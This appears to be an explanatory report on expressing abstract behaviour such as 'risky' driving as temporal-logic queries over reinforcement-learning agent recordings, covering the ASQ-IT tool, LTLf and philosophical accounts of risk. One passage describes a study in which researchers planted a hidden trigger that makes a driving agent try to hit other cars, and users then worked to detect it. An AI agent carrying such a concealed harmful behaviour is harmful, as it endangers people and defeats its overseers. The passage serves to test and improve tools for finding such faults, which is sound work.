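# Asking for "risky" behaviour: how to specify abstract properties of an agent's trajectories

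## Trajectories, predicates and temporal logic

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes actions that change its surroundings, such as a program that steers a simulated car or the controller of a robot arm. Many agents learn through reinforcement learning, which gives them a numerical reward for good results. The result is usually a neural network that nobody can read as a set of rules. One way to find out what such an agent does is to record it at work and search the recordings. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool for this kind of search, built for people with no background in logic. It answers a request such as "starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4" with matching video clips.

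People also want to search for kinds of behaviour. Someone deciding whether a driving agent is fit for the road would want to see the clips in which it drives riskily, but "risky" is much harder to search for than "lane 1". It describes a stretch of behaviour, so it can't be judged from a single frame. Before a computer can search for risky driving, somebody has to define it as a condition on recordings, and the candidate definitions disagree. Comparing them requires terms from reinforcement learning to describe the agent and what it does, and terms from logic to state conditions on sequences.

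### The agent and its recording

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the environment as the system the agent interacts with. A state describes the environment at one moment. In the highway simulator that Amitai and colleagues used, the state is a table of the positions and speeds of the agent's car and the cars closest to it. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here speeding up, slowing down or changing lane. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Some policies always pick the same action in the same state. Others pick at random, taking action a in state s with probability π(a | s).

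*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the cycle that produces a recording. At each time step, the agent observes the state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. This change depends partly on the action and partly on the environment itself (other cars keep driving whatever the agent does). It may also involve chance, so the same action in the same state can lead to different results. A trajectory is the sequence of states, and actions where needed, produced by repeating this cycle. Santana also includes rewards, which are used for training, but the definitions that follow don't need them. A clip is a short trajectory shown as video, with one frame for each state.

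Textbooks usually assume the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a car, the state must therefore include speeds as well as positions, because two cars six metres apart could be sitting in a traffic jam or half a second from a collision.

### From states to labels

The highway simulator's state consists only of coordinates and does not label lanes. State predicates define such concepts in terms of the coordinates. A state predicate is a yes-or-no property that a program can check on one state, or formally a function p from states to {true, false}. For the predicate lane-1, Amitai and colleagues test whether the agent's car lies within a fixed range of vertical coordinates. For behind, they compare horizontal positions to test whether another car in the agent's lane is further ahead. The predicate is true whether that car is five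 metres ahead or fifty.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, define a predicate using any function g that turns a state into a number. The predicate is true when g(s) > 0. For example, "the gap is below 10 metres" becomes 10 − gap(s) > 0. The function returns 1 at a gap of 9 metres and 8 at a gap of 2 metres, but the predicate is true in both cases. (This report later uses the number itself, called the margin, to measure risk.) Predicates can also concern what the agent does. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, define them on pairs of a state and an action, which allows a predicate such as "brakes".

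Once somebody has chosen the predicates, each state gets a label, which is the set of predicates that are true in it. If a car is in the top lane with another car somewhere ahead, the state's label is {lane-1, behind}. If the car ahead turns off, the label becomes {lane-1}. Labelling every state in order turns the trajectory into a sequence of labels, which logicians call a trace. The search then runs on the trace, which contains only the information the predicates capture.

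### Linear temporal logic over finite traces

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic in 1977 for checking computer programs. The original version concerns infinite sequences, so it suits a continuously running program, such as an operating system, better than a video clip. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi examined LTLf, the version for finite sequences, and showed that this restriction changes more than one might expect. An LTLf formula can serve as a query, which a trajectory matches if its trace satisfies the formula.

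The grammar is short. Every predicate p is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and), X φ (next) and φ U ψ (until). Their meaning is defined step by step on a trace with steps 1 to n:

- p is true at step i if p belongs to the label of step i.
- ¬φ is true at step i if φ is false there.
- φ ∧ ψ is true at step i if both φ and ψ are true there.
- X φ is true at step i if there is a step i + 1 and φ is true at it.
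- φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step k, with i ≤ k ≤ n, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including k.

Two more operators are shorthand. F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ holds at every step from the current one to the end. "Or" and "if … then" are defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1.

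In an example clip of three steps, the car drives in lane 1 on an open road for two steps, then moves behind a lorry in another lane. With the predicates lane-1 and behind, the clip's trace is {lane-1}, {lane-1}, {behind}. The table gives the truth value of each formula at each step, and the column for step 1 shows whether the formula is true of the whole clip.

| Formula | Read aloud | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
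|---|---|---|---|---|
| X lane-1 | "next, lane 1" | true | false | false |
| F behind | "eventually behind" | true | true | true |
| G lane-1 | "always lane 1" | false | false | false |
| lane-1 U behind | "lane 1 until behind" | true | true | true |

A program can fill in such a row from right to left. For the last formula, it starts at step 3, where behind is true, so the "until" is true. At step 2, behind is false, but lane-1 is true and the "until" is true one step later, so the "until" is true at step 2 as well. The same reasoning applies to step 1. Longer formulas need one row for each part.

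The formula is true even though the car has already left lane 1 at step 3, because the standard reading of "until" only requires lane-1 to hold at the steps before behind becomes true. The formal clause that Amitai and colleagues print is stricter. It also requires the first condition to hold at the step where the second becomes true, which would make the formula false here. The standard reading does require the second condition to come true at some point, so a car that stays in lane 1 to the end of the clip and never has anyone in front of it fails "lane 1 until behind".

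The last step of a clip has no next step, so X φ ("next φ") is false there whatever φ is. The formula ¬X true therefore holds only at the last step and can be used to mark the end of a clip. The lane-change request from the beginning can then be written lane-1 ∧ F(¬X true ∧ lane-4). Vin and Miller (2025), in *LeanLTL*, also describe a weak "next", which is true at the last step whatever φ is.

People often misread this notation. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed students, and also researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics. About a third of the formulas that the symposium group wrote from English descriptions were wrong. One error they catalogue is reading XX red as a claim about both of the next two steps, when it concerns only the second. In *Tempus fugit*, Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026) built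 a computer game in which players learn to read temporal formulas by casting spells. So even with a settled definition of "risky", a person who writes it as a formula may well end up searching for something else.

### Two clips with the same labels

The running example is two invented highway clips of five steps each. In both, the agent's car stays in lane 1 behind another car, and there is no crash. The clips differ in the gap to the car ahead.

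| Step | Gap in clip A | Gap in clip B | Label in both clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 30 m | {lane-1, behind} |
| 2 | 22 m | 28 m | {lane-1, behind} |
| 3 | 12 m | 25 m | {lane-1, behind} |
| 4 | 6 m | 24 m | {lane-1, behind} |
| 5 | 20 m | 26 m | {lane-1, behind} |

Most people would call only clip A risky. In clip A, the gap to the car ahead shrinks from 30 metres to 6 in three steps. It shrinks by 6 metres in the last of these, and if it had done so again in the next step, the car would have hit the one ahead. In clip B, the gap never shrinks by more than 3 metres in a step.

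No LTLf formula using the predicates lane-1, behind and crash can distinguish clips A and B. For example, "always behind" is true of both and "eventually crash" is false of both. Each predicate has the same truth value at every step of A as at the same step of B, because its value depends only on the label. "Not" and "and" combine these values, while "next" and "until" also depend on values at other steps and on the clip's length, which is five in both cases. Any formula built from these predicates and operators therefore has the same truth value for both clips.

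*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) treats a formula over traces of a fixed length as a classifier whose inputs are yes-or-no facts, one for each predicate at each step. Three predicates over five steps make fifteen facts. Clips A and B have the same fifteen (no for crash at every step, yes for the other two predicates), so any formula over these predicates puts both clips in the same class.

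A more powerful logic over the same labels would not help. De Giacomo and Vardi show that LTLf cannot express some simple patterns, such as a trace having an even number of steps, and they propose a stronger language, LDLf, that can. But LDLf formulas are also evaluated on the labels, so they cannot distinguish trajectories whose labels are identical.

The obvious fix is to add a predicate, close, that is true when the gap is below 10 metres. F close is then true of clip A, because of step 4, and false of clip B. This may be enough for many purposes, but the difficulty is now in choosing the threshold. Any threshold above 6 metres and up to 24 separates the clips, while at 5 metres neither matches and at 28 both do. Nothing in the logic determines which threshold to use. A fixed distance also ignores speed, although six metres is an ordinary gap in a traffic jam and an alarming one on a motorway.

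Vin and Miller point out that ordinary temporal logic treats a condition such as "distance to the car is below 100" as a proposition with no link to the distance itself, and they describe extensions that allow arithmetic inside formulas. With these, one can ask for clips in which the gap at some point halves from one step to the next. Clip A matches (12 metres, then 6) and clip B does not. This query is more interesting than a fixed threshold, and it partly accounts for speed. But someone still has to decide that halving the gap makes driving risky, and going from 200 metres to 100 may not be.

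A further obstacle is that linear-time logics describe the runs that actually happen, not the ones that are possible, as De Giacomo and Vardi remark in a discussion of planning. Better measurements of the clip would not remove this obstacle. Their example is an action with a precondition. LTLf can express that whenever the action occurs, its precondition was met, but not that whenever the precondition is met, the action could occur. Similarly, a possible crash seems to be the reason for calling clip A risky, but the crash did not happen, so it is not in the recording. Some logics, including probabilistic temporal logic, can refer to the futures possible from a given state, but applying them requires more than a recording.

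Clips A and B therefore match exactly the same queries over lane-1, behind and crash, yet a person watching them would readily say which one is risky. A query can tell them apart only if we add something to the labels or to the logic.

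## Searching an agent's recordings with state predicates

ASQ-IT, the search tool from the opening example, works even on agents whose internals are inaccessible. Amitai and colleagues published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024, after posting a first version in January 2023. To prepare an agent for searching, a developer only has to run it in a simulator and save the states it passes through. Someone who knows the simulator well writes the predicates as short functions, and a program applies them to every saved state, so nobody has to label frames by hand. This all happens before anyone searches, so each search only looks through recordings that are already labelled.

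### From free text to menus

Amitai and colleagues first let people ask for any behaviour they liked. Some of their pilot studies used Frogger, an old arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. They asked people which of the agent's behaviours they would find problematic, positive or curious. The answers included "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" and "The Frog can hop away from vehicles". A program can't search for either description as written. The first doesn't specify how long the frog must wait, and the second is about what the frog is able to do, while a recording contains only what it did.

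The researchers then taught participants a template with a start state, an end state and a list of forbidden actions. A request to see the frog cross the river without turning back became "start before the river, never move down, end above the river". Requests became much better defined. The printed formula joins the start state to the rest with "if … then", so it would also match every clip that starts somewhere else. The final version uses "and" instead. The researchers finally replaced the text boxes with drop-down menus to prevent typing errors and keep the choice manageable.

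In the menus, the user chooses predicates for the first frame, s, and for the last frame, e. The user can also constrain a predicate c, such as "behind", between those frames. An empty field places no restriction on the clip. The program turns the choices into an LTLf formula.

| Menu choice | Formula | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| c changes | s ∧ c ∧ F¬c ∧ FG e | c is true in the first frame and false in some later frame |
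| c stays constant | s ∧ c ∧ X(c U e) | c remains true until the end state comes |
| c changes into d | s ∧ c ∧ ¬d ∧ F(¬c ∧ d) ∧ FG e | c is true at first, and later d is true instead |

On a finite clip, the expression FG e ("eventually always e") means only that e is true in the last frame. If "always e" holds from any step onwards, then e holds in the last frame. Conversely, if e holds in the last frame, then "always e" holds there too, because no frames follow it.

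In the second row, a search for drives that stay behind another car can return a drive in which the other car turns off in the last frame if "until" has its standard meaning, but not if it has the stricter meaning that Amitai and colleagues print. The paper's worked example also has two verdicts the wrong way round. By the paper's own definitions, a car that spends all three frames in lane 1 satisfies "always lane 1", and a car that leaves the lane in the third frame does not.

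The highway menus allow 30,000 different queries (5 start positions, 5 start lanes, 6 end positions, 5 end lanes and 40 constraint combinations), but the search program behind them accepts any LTLf formula. An earlier interface let users add intermediate states, so they could find a zig-zag from lane 1 to lane 4 and back with lane-1 ∧ F(lane-4 ∧ F lane-1). The menus are limited because beginners have to understand them, and a developer could expand them with little work. Adding predicates takes more thought, since somebody has to define each one.

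### Finding the clips

Suppose a user wants drives that start in lane 1 behind another car, end in lane 4, and at some point have no car ahead. The user sets the start to lane-1 and behind, sets the end to lane-4, and chooses "behind changes". This gives the formula φ = lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ F¬behind ∧ FG lane-4. The table shows an invented eight-step recording and what the program has found after reading each step.

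| Step | Label | Found so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {lane-2} | nothing |
| 2 | {lane-1} | nothing |
| 3 | {lane-1, behind} | a possible start |
| 4 | {lane-1, behind} | a possible start |
| 5 | {lane-2} | a start, then a step with no car ahead |
| 6 | {lane-3} | a start, then a step with no car ahead |
| 7 | {lane-4} | a complete match |
| 8 | {lane-4} | not yet read |

The program keeps track of this with a finite automaton, a machine that reads one label at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states, some of which count as accepting. De Giacomo and Vardi showed that every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. A match can begin anywhere in the recording, so ASQ-IT first builds the automaton for Fφ, "eventually φ". In the example, this automaton accepts after step 7, which shows that a matching clip ends there but not where the clip begins.

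To find the beginning, Amitai and colleagues run a second automaton, the one for φ itself, in reverse. It starts from its accepting states and reads the labels backwards from step 7 until it can reach its initial state. The agent is not in lane 1 at steps 7, 6 and 5. At step 4 it is in lane 1 and behind another car, so the backward pass stops there, and the user sees steps 4 to 7. The search then restarts at step 8.

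Steps 3 to 7 also match the query, but the backward pass stops at the first possible start, so it returns the shortest clip with the given end. Each new search begins after the end of the last clip, so the clips never overlap. The program reads each recording at most twice, and its running time grows in proportion to the recording's length. Over ten test queries, the search took 0.19 seconds on average, less than the 0.39 seconds needed to make the video. Turning the formula into an automaton took longest, at 1.16 seconds. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows double-exponentially with the formula's length, which is another reason to keep the menu queries short.

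Amitai and colleagues also set a minimum and a maximum clip length. They wanted the maximum because a long clip can have the right start and end while the agent does many unrelated things in the middle. Without a minimum, someone who asks for drives that start and end in lane 1 would get clips a frame or two long, since almost any moment in lane 1 qualifies.

### Two user studies

In the first study, Amitai and colleagues tested whether people without training in logic could follow the menus. They recruited forty people online and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Two questions showed a clip and asked which query could have produced it, two gave a description in words and asked for the query, and two gave a query and asked for the description. About 90% of participants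 answered correctly on each of four questions, and on all six they did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Two confusions accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers. Some people mixed up "behind" and "in front of". Others misunderstood the constraint, usually by ignoring it and using only the start and end states. The second confusion matters more in a search for risky driving, because the constraint is the only part of the menu that covers what happens between the first frame and the last.

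The questions asked participants to pick the right query from four, which is easier than writing one from an empty menu. Participants could also keep experimenting with the tool while they answered. So the study shows that most beginners can read these queries after a short lesson, but it gives weaker evidence that they can write them. Participants rated the tool as effective on most measures but neutral on efficiency, and several wanted fewer options.

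The second study set the harder task of finding a fault the researchers had planted. They built an agent from two policies. The first drove normally until the car was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. From then on, the second policy tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning had to work out what triggered the change. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five used HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier program that selects clips itself by scoring the importance of the situations in them.

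Before using their tool on this agent, participants watched two clips of the fault and proposed explanations. After using it, they gave a final answer. An answer scored 3 for the exact trigger, 2 for the exact trigger among several suggestions, 1 for a partly correct trigger and 0 for an unrelated one.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score before | 1.0 | 2.0 |
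| Mean score after | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Higher, same, lower | 4, 4, 0 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Exact trigger in the final answer | 4 | 1 |

The scores alone don't establish the clear advantage that Amitai and colleagues see for ASQ-IT here. If the choice of tool made no difference, and the same five people would have found the trigger either way, chance would still put at least four of them in the ASQ-IT group nearly a third of the time. The ASQ-IT group also started a full point lower, so it had more room to improve.

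The scoring is also a problem, because the final answer had to be a single explanation, so nobody could score 2 at the end. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had started with a 2 by naming the right trigger among several. When they had to choose one, one user chose correctly and rose to 3, while the other two fell to 1. Part of the group's drop from 2.0 to 1.4 therefore comes from the change in rules. Only one ASQ-IT user had started with a 2, and that user rose to 3.

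The interviews are more informative than the averages. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first explanation, against one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. One ASQ-IT user suspected that being in lane 2 and above another car was the trigger, searched for that combination, and saw the car start to lose control. The same person then searched for each condition separately and ruled out lane 2 alone. This was a proper test of the hypothesis because the user could search for cases that would refute it, whereas HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for such a case to appear. Three of them dropped the correct explanation for a broader one that was only partly right. A study of thirteen people can show that this way of working is possible and that some people adopt it readily, but not how much the tool improves the average person's answers.

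### Asking for a condition instead of a clip

With ASQ-IT, the user supplies a condition and gets examples. Other methods take a behaviour and return a condition. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that lets a robot answer questions about its own controller. When a person asks when the robot will take a certain action, the system looks for a combination of predicates that covers most of the relevant states and puts it into a sentence. For example, a driving agent asked when it brakes might answer "when I am behind another car in lane 1".

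This saves the user from watching clips and guessing at the pattern. But Amitai and colleagues point out that the method needs annotations from a programmer with access to the agent's code, and that users must ask questions in a fixed form. The answers also can't be more detailed than the predicates. If the agent in clip A of the running example braked because the gap had shrunk to 6 metres, a system whose only predicates were lane-1 and behind could not give that reason.

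Query checking also searches for a condition, but the user decides what role the condition plays. *Temporal-Logic Queries* (Chan, 2000) introduced the method. The user writes a temporal formula with a hole in it, marked "?", and the program finds what can fill the hole to make the formula true. For "always ?", it finds what is true at all times. For "always, if ? then eventually an acknowledgement", it finds what guarantees a later acknowledgement. Many conditions could fill the hole, so Chan looks for the one that makes the strongest true statement. Some queries, such as "eventually ?", may have no single best answer, because two conditions can each be true at some point but never at the same time.

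Chan's method requires a model of all the system's possible runs, which nobody has for a neural network driving in traffic. *Temporal-Logic Query Checking over Finite Data Streams* (Huang and Cleaveland, 2020) adapts the idea to a set of finite recordings. One of its example queries finds the conditions that always lead to an error later. In the highway simulator, the corresponding query would be G(? → F crash), which means "whenever ? is true, a crash follows at some point".

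Neither clip A nor clip B contains a crash, so "a crash follows" is false at every step, and the formula is true only if ? is also false at every step. The broadest condition that meets this requirement is "any label except the one in the clips". The program would return this condition as a correct solution, though it doesn't identify what makes driving dangerous.

More recordings, some with crashes, would give better answers, but the query would still be too strict for risk. Query checking finds conditions that were always followed by a crash, and most risky driving ends without one. A single clip in which the car follows too closely without crashing is enough to remove "follows too closely" from the answer. Huang and Cleaveland describe solutions to their example as conditions guaranteed to trigger an error, but that guarantee covers only the recordings the program was given. The number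 of computation steps also grows exponentially with the size of the automaton in the worst case. To get answers that people could read, Huang and Cleaveland ran their first experiments on sets of three predicates.

*Pointwise-in-time diagnostics for reinforcement learning during training and runtime* (2024) describes a related method for users who already have both a recording and a set of temporal-logic rules. The user picks a moment in the trajectory and gets the status of each rule at that moment, such as whether the agent has finished a subtask.

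### What an answer proves

If ASQ-IT returns a clip, the agent has shown the behaviour the user searched for at least once, provided that the predicates compute what their names suggest and the formula means what the user intended. The user can check both by watching the clip. One clip is enough evidence for a claim such as "this agent sometimes cuts across three lanes".

The clips that ASQ-IT returns don't show how often the agent behaves that way. ASQ-IT displays up to four clips at a time, chosen at random from all the matches, so the user first sees four clips whether the library holds five matches or five thousand. Estimating the rate requires counting the episodes (separate runs of the simulator from a fresh start) that contain a match. Counting clips would mislead, because one episode can produce several. If 3 of 300 independent episodes contain a match, the estimated rate is 1%, with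 a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

An empty result is also informative if the library is large enough. If each episode has probability p of containing the behaviour, the probability that none of n independent episodes contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 0.049, so an agent that showed the behaviour in at least 1% of episodes would produce an empty result less than 5% of the time. Finding no match in 300 episodes therefore bounds the rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes. Bounding the rate of something as rare as a serious crash should be would take an enormous library.

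The bound applies only to the conditions of the recordings, with the same policy, the same kind of traffic and the same starting positions. It also requires independent episodes, so 300 pieces of one long drive don't qualify. Even when these conditions hold, the library may contain few examples of the situation that triggers a fault. The planted fault in the second study appeared only when the car was in lane 2 and above another car. Suppose that situation came up in 10 of 300 episodes, and none of the 300 ended in a crash. The overall crash rate would then be below about 1%, but the rate among episodes with the trigger could still be as high as 26%, since the chance of seeing no crash in ten such episodes would be 0.74¹⁰, which is also about 0.05. A careful user therefore searches for the situation and counts how often it occurs before drawing conclusions from the absence of a crash.

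In an earlier task, the participant who tested the lane 2 explanation had asked for drives from lane 3 to lane 1, hoping to challenge the agent and perhaps see it crash on the way. The experimenter had to explain that the tool only shows recorded drives that started in lane 3 and ended in lane 1. A search cannot give the agent a new task. It also leaves out failed attempts to reach lane 1, so finding many successful lane changes is not evidence that the agent is good at them.

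A search can miss behaviour that is in the library. A lane change that takes longer than the maximum clip length will not appear, and a mistake in the formula can exclude everything. In systems that work from camera images, the labels may be wrong. *EMMA* (2026) describes a system for searching recordings of robots and other physical agents by the type, colour or position of objects. Its results are approximate because a neural network recognises the objects and the system skips some scenes to save time, so an empty result may only mean that the system missed the object. The calculation with 300 episodes assumes a search that misses nothing. ASQ-IT comes closer to this because its predicates use exact coordinates from the simulator.

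### What people wanted to ask

At the end of the first study, Amitai and colleagues asked participants what was missing. Most wanted to specify the agent's speed and its distance from other cars. When asked which situations interested them, they mostly named critical ones, such as obstacles on the road, merging lanes, emergency vehicles, and the agent evading a car that suddenly accelerates or brakes. Amitai and colleagues say these are complex or impossible to express in LTLf.

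Speed and distance are easy to specify because the simulator's states already contain both. A domain expert could add the predicate "close" to the menu in a few minutes, once somebody had settled on a threshold. Finding an emergency vehicle requires only a simulator that includes one and a predicate that recognises it. Evading another car is harder to specify, because it means that the agent would otherwise have collided with the car, not merely that it changed lanes nearby. That collision, like the possible crash in clip A, is not in the recording.

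Without a predicate for distance, a user who wants to check how the agent follows other cars might search for drives that start and end in lane 1, with "behind stays constant". This search matches both clip A and clip B, so the user would have to watch the videos to find the risky one. With thousands of matches, they would have to watch so many videos that the search tool would be of little use.

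Developers of agents based on language models have a similar problem. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes a database for recordings of such agents, which consist mostly of text. Some of the patterns it is meant to find resemble ASQ-IT queries. For example, an agent might edit a file, fail a test and then edit the same file again, which may be a sign that its approach isn't working. But many of the conditions, such as whether the agent made an unsupported claim, depend on the meaning of a passage and can't be checked by comparing coordinates. Zheng and Yang also note that a sequence can be unsafe even when each action in it looks acceptable, so checking the steps one at a time is not enough.

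In future work, Amitai and colleagues would like to go beyond state predicates and develop a language for more abstract queries that would, for example, let users ask for "risky" behaviours. They don't define "risky", and neither did their participants. When asked what they wanted to see, the participants listed dangerous situations but gave no rule for recognising others.

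## What "risky" means: three accounts and the choices each leaves open

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years, and its final report suggested that each author define the word in their own way and explain that definition clearly. O'Sullivan and Mace (2024) quote this story in *Reverse-Engineering Risk* before trying to work out what the concept is for. Anyone who wants to search for risky driving also has to choose a definition and state it clearly, because the computer will apply whatever definition it gets.

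Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), lists five technical senses of the word:

- an unwanted event that may or may not happen ("a crash is one of the risks of driving")
- the cause of such an event ("tailgating is a risk")
- the probability of the event ("the risk of a crash on this trip is one in a million")
- the event's expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by its severity
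- the fact that somebody is deciding with known probabilities, as in "decision under risk"

The first two senses don't help to sort clips, because a crash is possible on almost any drive. The fifth describes the decision-maker's knowledge, and Hansson points out that it strictly fits only textbook cases such as fair dice. That leaves the third sense, probability, and the fourth, expected harm, which can rank risks differently. A 1 in 100 chance of a £300 scrape has an expected cost of £3, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of a £2 million pile-up has an expected cost of £20. The scrape is the greater risk by probability, but the pile-up is greater by expected harm.

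Expected harm has been a technical meaning of "risk" since a study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975, and many disciplines now treat it as the standard one. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, doubt that ordinary speakers use the word this way. A plane crash is so much worse than sitting next to an irritating person that its expected harm could well be greater, but it would be misleading to say that a passenger runs a greater risk of crashing than of having an irritating neighbour. Ebert and colleagues therefore compare only outcomes that are equally bad.

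### Events, situations, actions and policies

People describe events, situations, actions and policies as "risky". In clip A of the running example, the gap to the car ahead shrinks from 30 metres to 6. The event is the crash that might have followed. The situation is the state of the road at a given step, such as step 4, when the gap is 6 metres. An action is something the agent did, such as keeping its speed at step 3. The policy determines all the agent's actions, on this drive and every other.

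An agent can be in a risky situation without having done anything risky, for example because another driver has cut in front of it. A policy can also be unacceptable even when no single trip looks dangerous. If each trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 10,000 independent trips is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The philosophical accounts mainly concern the risk of events, or more exactly of propositions such as "the car crashes". Ebert and colleagues set aside judgements about actions, such as "drilling into this wall is risky". *Metaphysics of risk and luck* (Hirvelä 2024) also treats risk as a property of propositions, partly because people ask about the risk that one thing *or* another will happen, and "or" joins propositions. To apply these accounts to a clip, we have to choose a moment and ask how great the risk of a crash was then.

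### Three accounts

The standard view is the probabilistic account, in which an event's risk is its probability given the evidence. If E is the evidence, event P is riskier than event Q exactly when Pr(P | E) > Pr(Q | E).

Duncan Pritchard proposed the modal account as a rival in *Risk* (2015). On this account, an event's risk depends on how easily it could happen, which philosophers describe using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and it is close to the actual world if little in the actual world would have to change to reach it. Event P is riskier than event Q exactly when the closest world in which P happens is closer to the actual world than any world in which Q happens.

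Pritchard illustrates the idea in The Philosophers' Magazine with Alex Honnold, who climbed the cliff El Capitan without ropes. Honnold was so skilled that he was unlikely to fall, but one slightly misplaced foot would have killed him. Pritchard concludes that the climb was high-risk despite the low probability of death. A defender of the probabilistic account could answer that even a 1% chance of dying is far higher than the chance on an ordinary day.

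Ebert and colleagues add the normic account, on which risk depends on how normal the event would be given the evidence. An event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation, whether or not it is rare. When a car fails to start, for example, the driver assumes that something must be wrong with the battery. P is riskier than Q exactly when, among the worlds that fit the evidence, the most normal ones in which P happens are more normal than the most normal ones in which Q happens.

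All three accounts can explain why clip A looks riskier than clip B, in which the gap never falls below 24 metres. A crash seems more probable in A. It would take a smaller change, since the gap would only have to shrink by another 6 metres after step 4. It would also need less explanation, because the agent was too close, whereas a crash in B would suggest something like brake failure.

### Two bombs with the same odds

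Pritchard uses two imaginary cases to distinguish the accounts. In both, an evil scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area. The first bomb will explode if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next lottery draw, which has a chance of about 1 in 14 million. The second will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs (about two kilometres), the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a full sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the chance of all three happening is also 1 in 14 million.

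Pritchard finds the lottery bomb clearly riskier. On the probabilistic account, the two bombs are equally risky. On the modal account, the lottery bomb is riskier, because a few balls could easily fall differently and set it off, while much more would have to change to set off the second bomb. The lottery bomb is also riskier on the normic account, because no set of lottery numbers needs a special explanation, while the Queen speaking a sentence of Polish would.

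Ebert and colleagues put the two cases to 105 people in the UK. When asked which bomb they would rather face, 55 chose the second, 17 chose the lottery bomb, and 33 had no clear preference. But most people (61, going by the published percentages) judged the risks equal, and only about a third thought the lottery bomb riskier. Of the 55 who preferred the second bomb, 21 said the risks were the same. So asking people which of two driving clips they would rather be in is not a reliable way to find out which they consider riskier.

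The survey gives only modest support to the probabilistic account. Participants read that each bomb had a 1 in 14 million chance of detonating before they said whether the risks were equal, so the wording may have led some to say they were. Those who sided with Pritchard may not have believed the odds. Ebert and colleagues asked a bookmaker about a similar ten-goal win and were quoted 5,000 to 1. Three independent events at about those odds would all happen only once in 125 billion tries, making the second bomb much less likely to explode than the lottery bomb. People may also rate the lottery bomb as riskier because its explosion is easier to imagine.

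A third bomb counts against Pritchard's side. It works like the lottery bomb, but the six numbers come from 1 to 99, so the chance of an explosion is about one in a billion. This bomb seems much less risky than the original, but the modal and normic accounts rate the two as equally risky, because in each lottery any combination could come up as easily and as normally as any other. Ebert and colleagues conclude that the normic account can't do everything a notion of risk should do. They suggest that the ordinary word "risk" covers both a probabilistic and a normic notion.

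### Whether small risks add up

Someone worried about being late for a meeting might check each possible cause. The car is nearly new, so the risk of a breakdown is low, and the roads are quiet, so the risk of a traffic jam is low too. If nothing else could cause a delay, the risk of being late seems low. Ebert and colleagues call this checklist reasoning. They find it in criminal trials, where the prosecution must prove each element of a theft beyond reasonable doubt, but nobody separately checks the combined doubt. Regulators who ignore every risk below a fixed level seem to reason the same way.

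If P and Q are each low-risk, it doesn't follow on the probabilistic account that "P or Q" is low-risk. A die has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on five and the same chance of landing on six, but a 1 in 3 chance of landing on five or six. The inference is valid on the modal and normic accounts. On the modal account, the closest world in which P or Q happens must be the closest P-world or the closest Q-world, so the risk of "P or Q" is the larger of the two risks. The same argument works on the normic account, with "most normal" in place of "closest".

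Ebert and colleagues count this in favour of the normic account, though they allow that the practices may need reform. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, count it against both the modal and normic accounts. Suppose one person loses a bet if a die lands on six, and another loses if it lands on five or six. The second person is at greater risk, yet both accounts imply that the risks are equal. Hirvelä and Paterson think that ignoring small risks is a practical shortcut and doesn't show that the risks fail to add up.

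For driving, their argument is stronger. A car that could crash in ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance, has a 9.6% chance of crashing. Anyone who treated that as a 1% risk could approve a very dangerous car.

### Bad events that actually happen

The actual world is closer to itself than any other world is, so on the modal account, whatever actually happens was at maximal risk of happening. Ebert and colleagues use the example of someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia. If the wall contains asbestos, the risk that it does is maximal, so the person can't judge the risk to be low without also judging that there is no asbestos.

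Hirvelä gives an even stranger case. Yen buys 999,999 of the million tickets in a lottery, and Triss buys the last one and wins. On the modal account, Yen ran a greater risk of losing than Triss did, simply because Yen lost.

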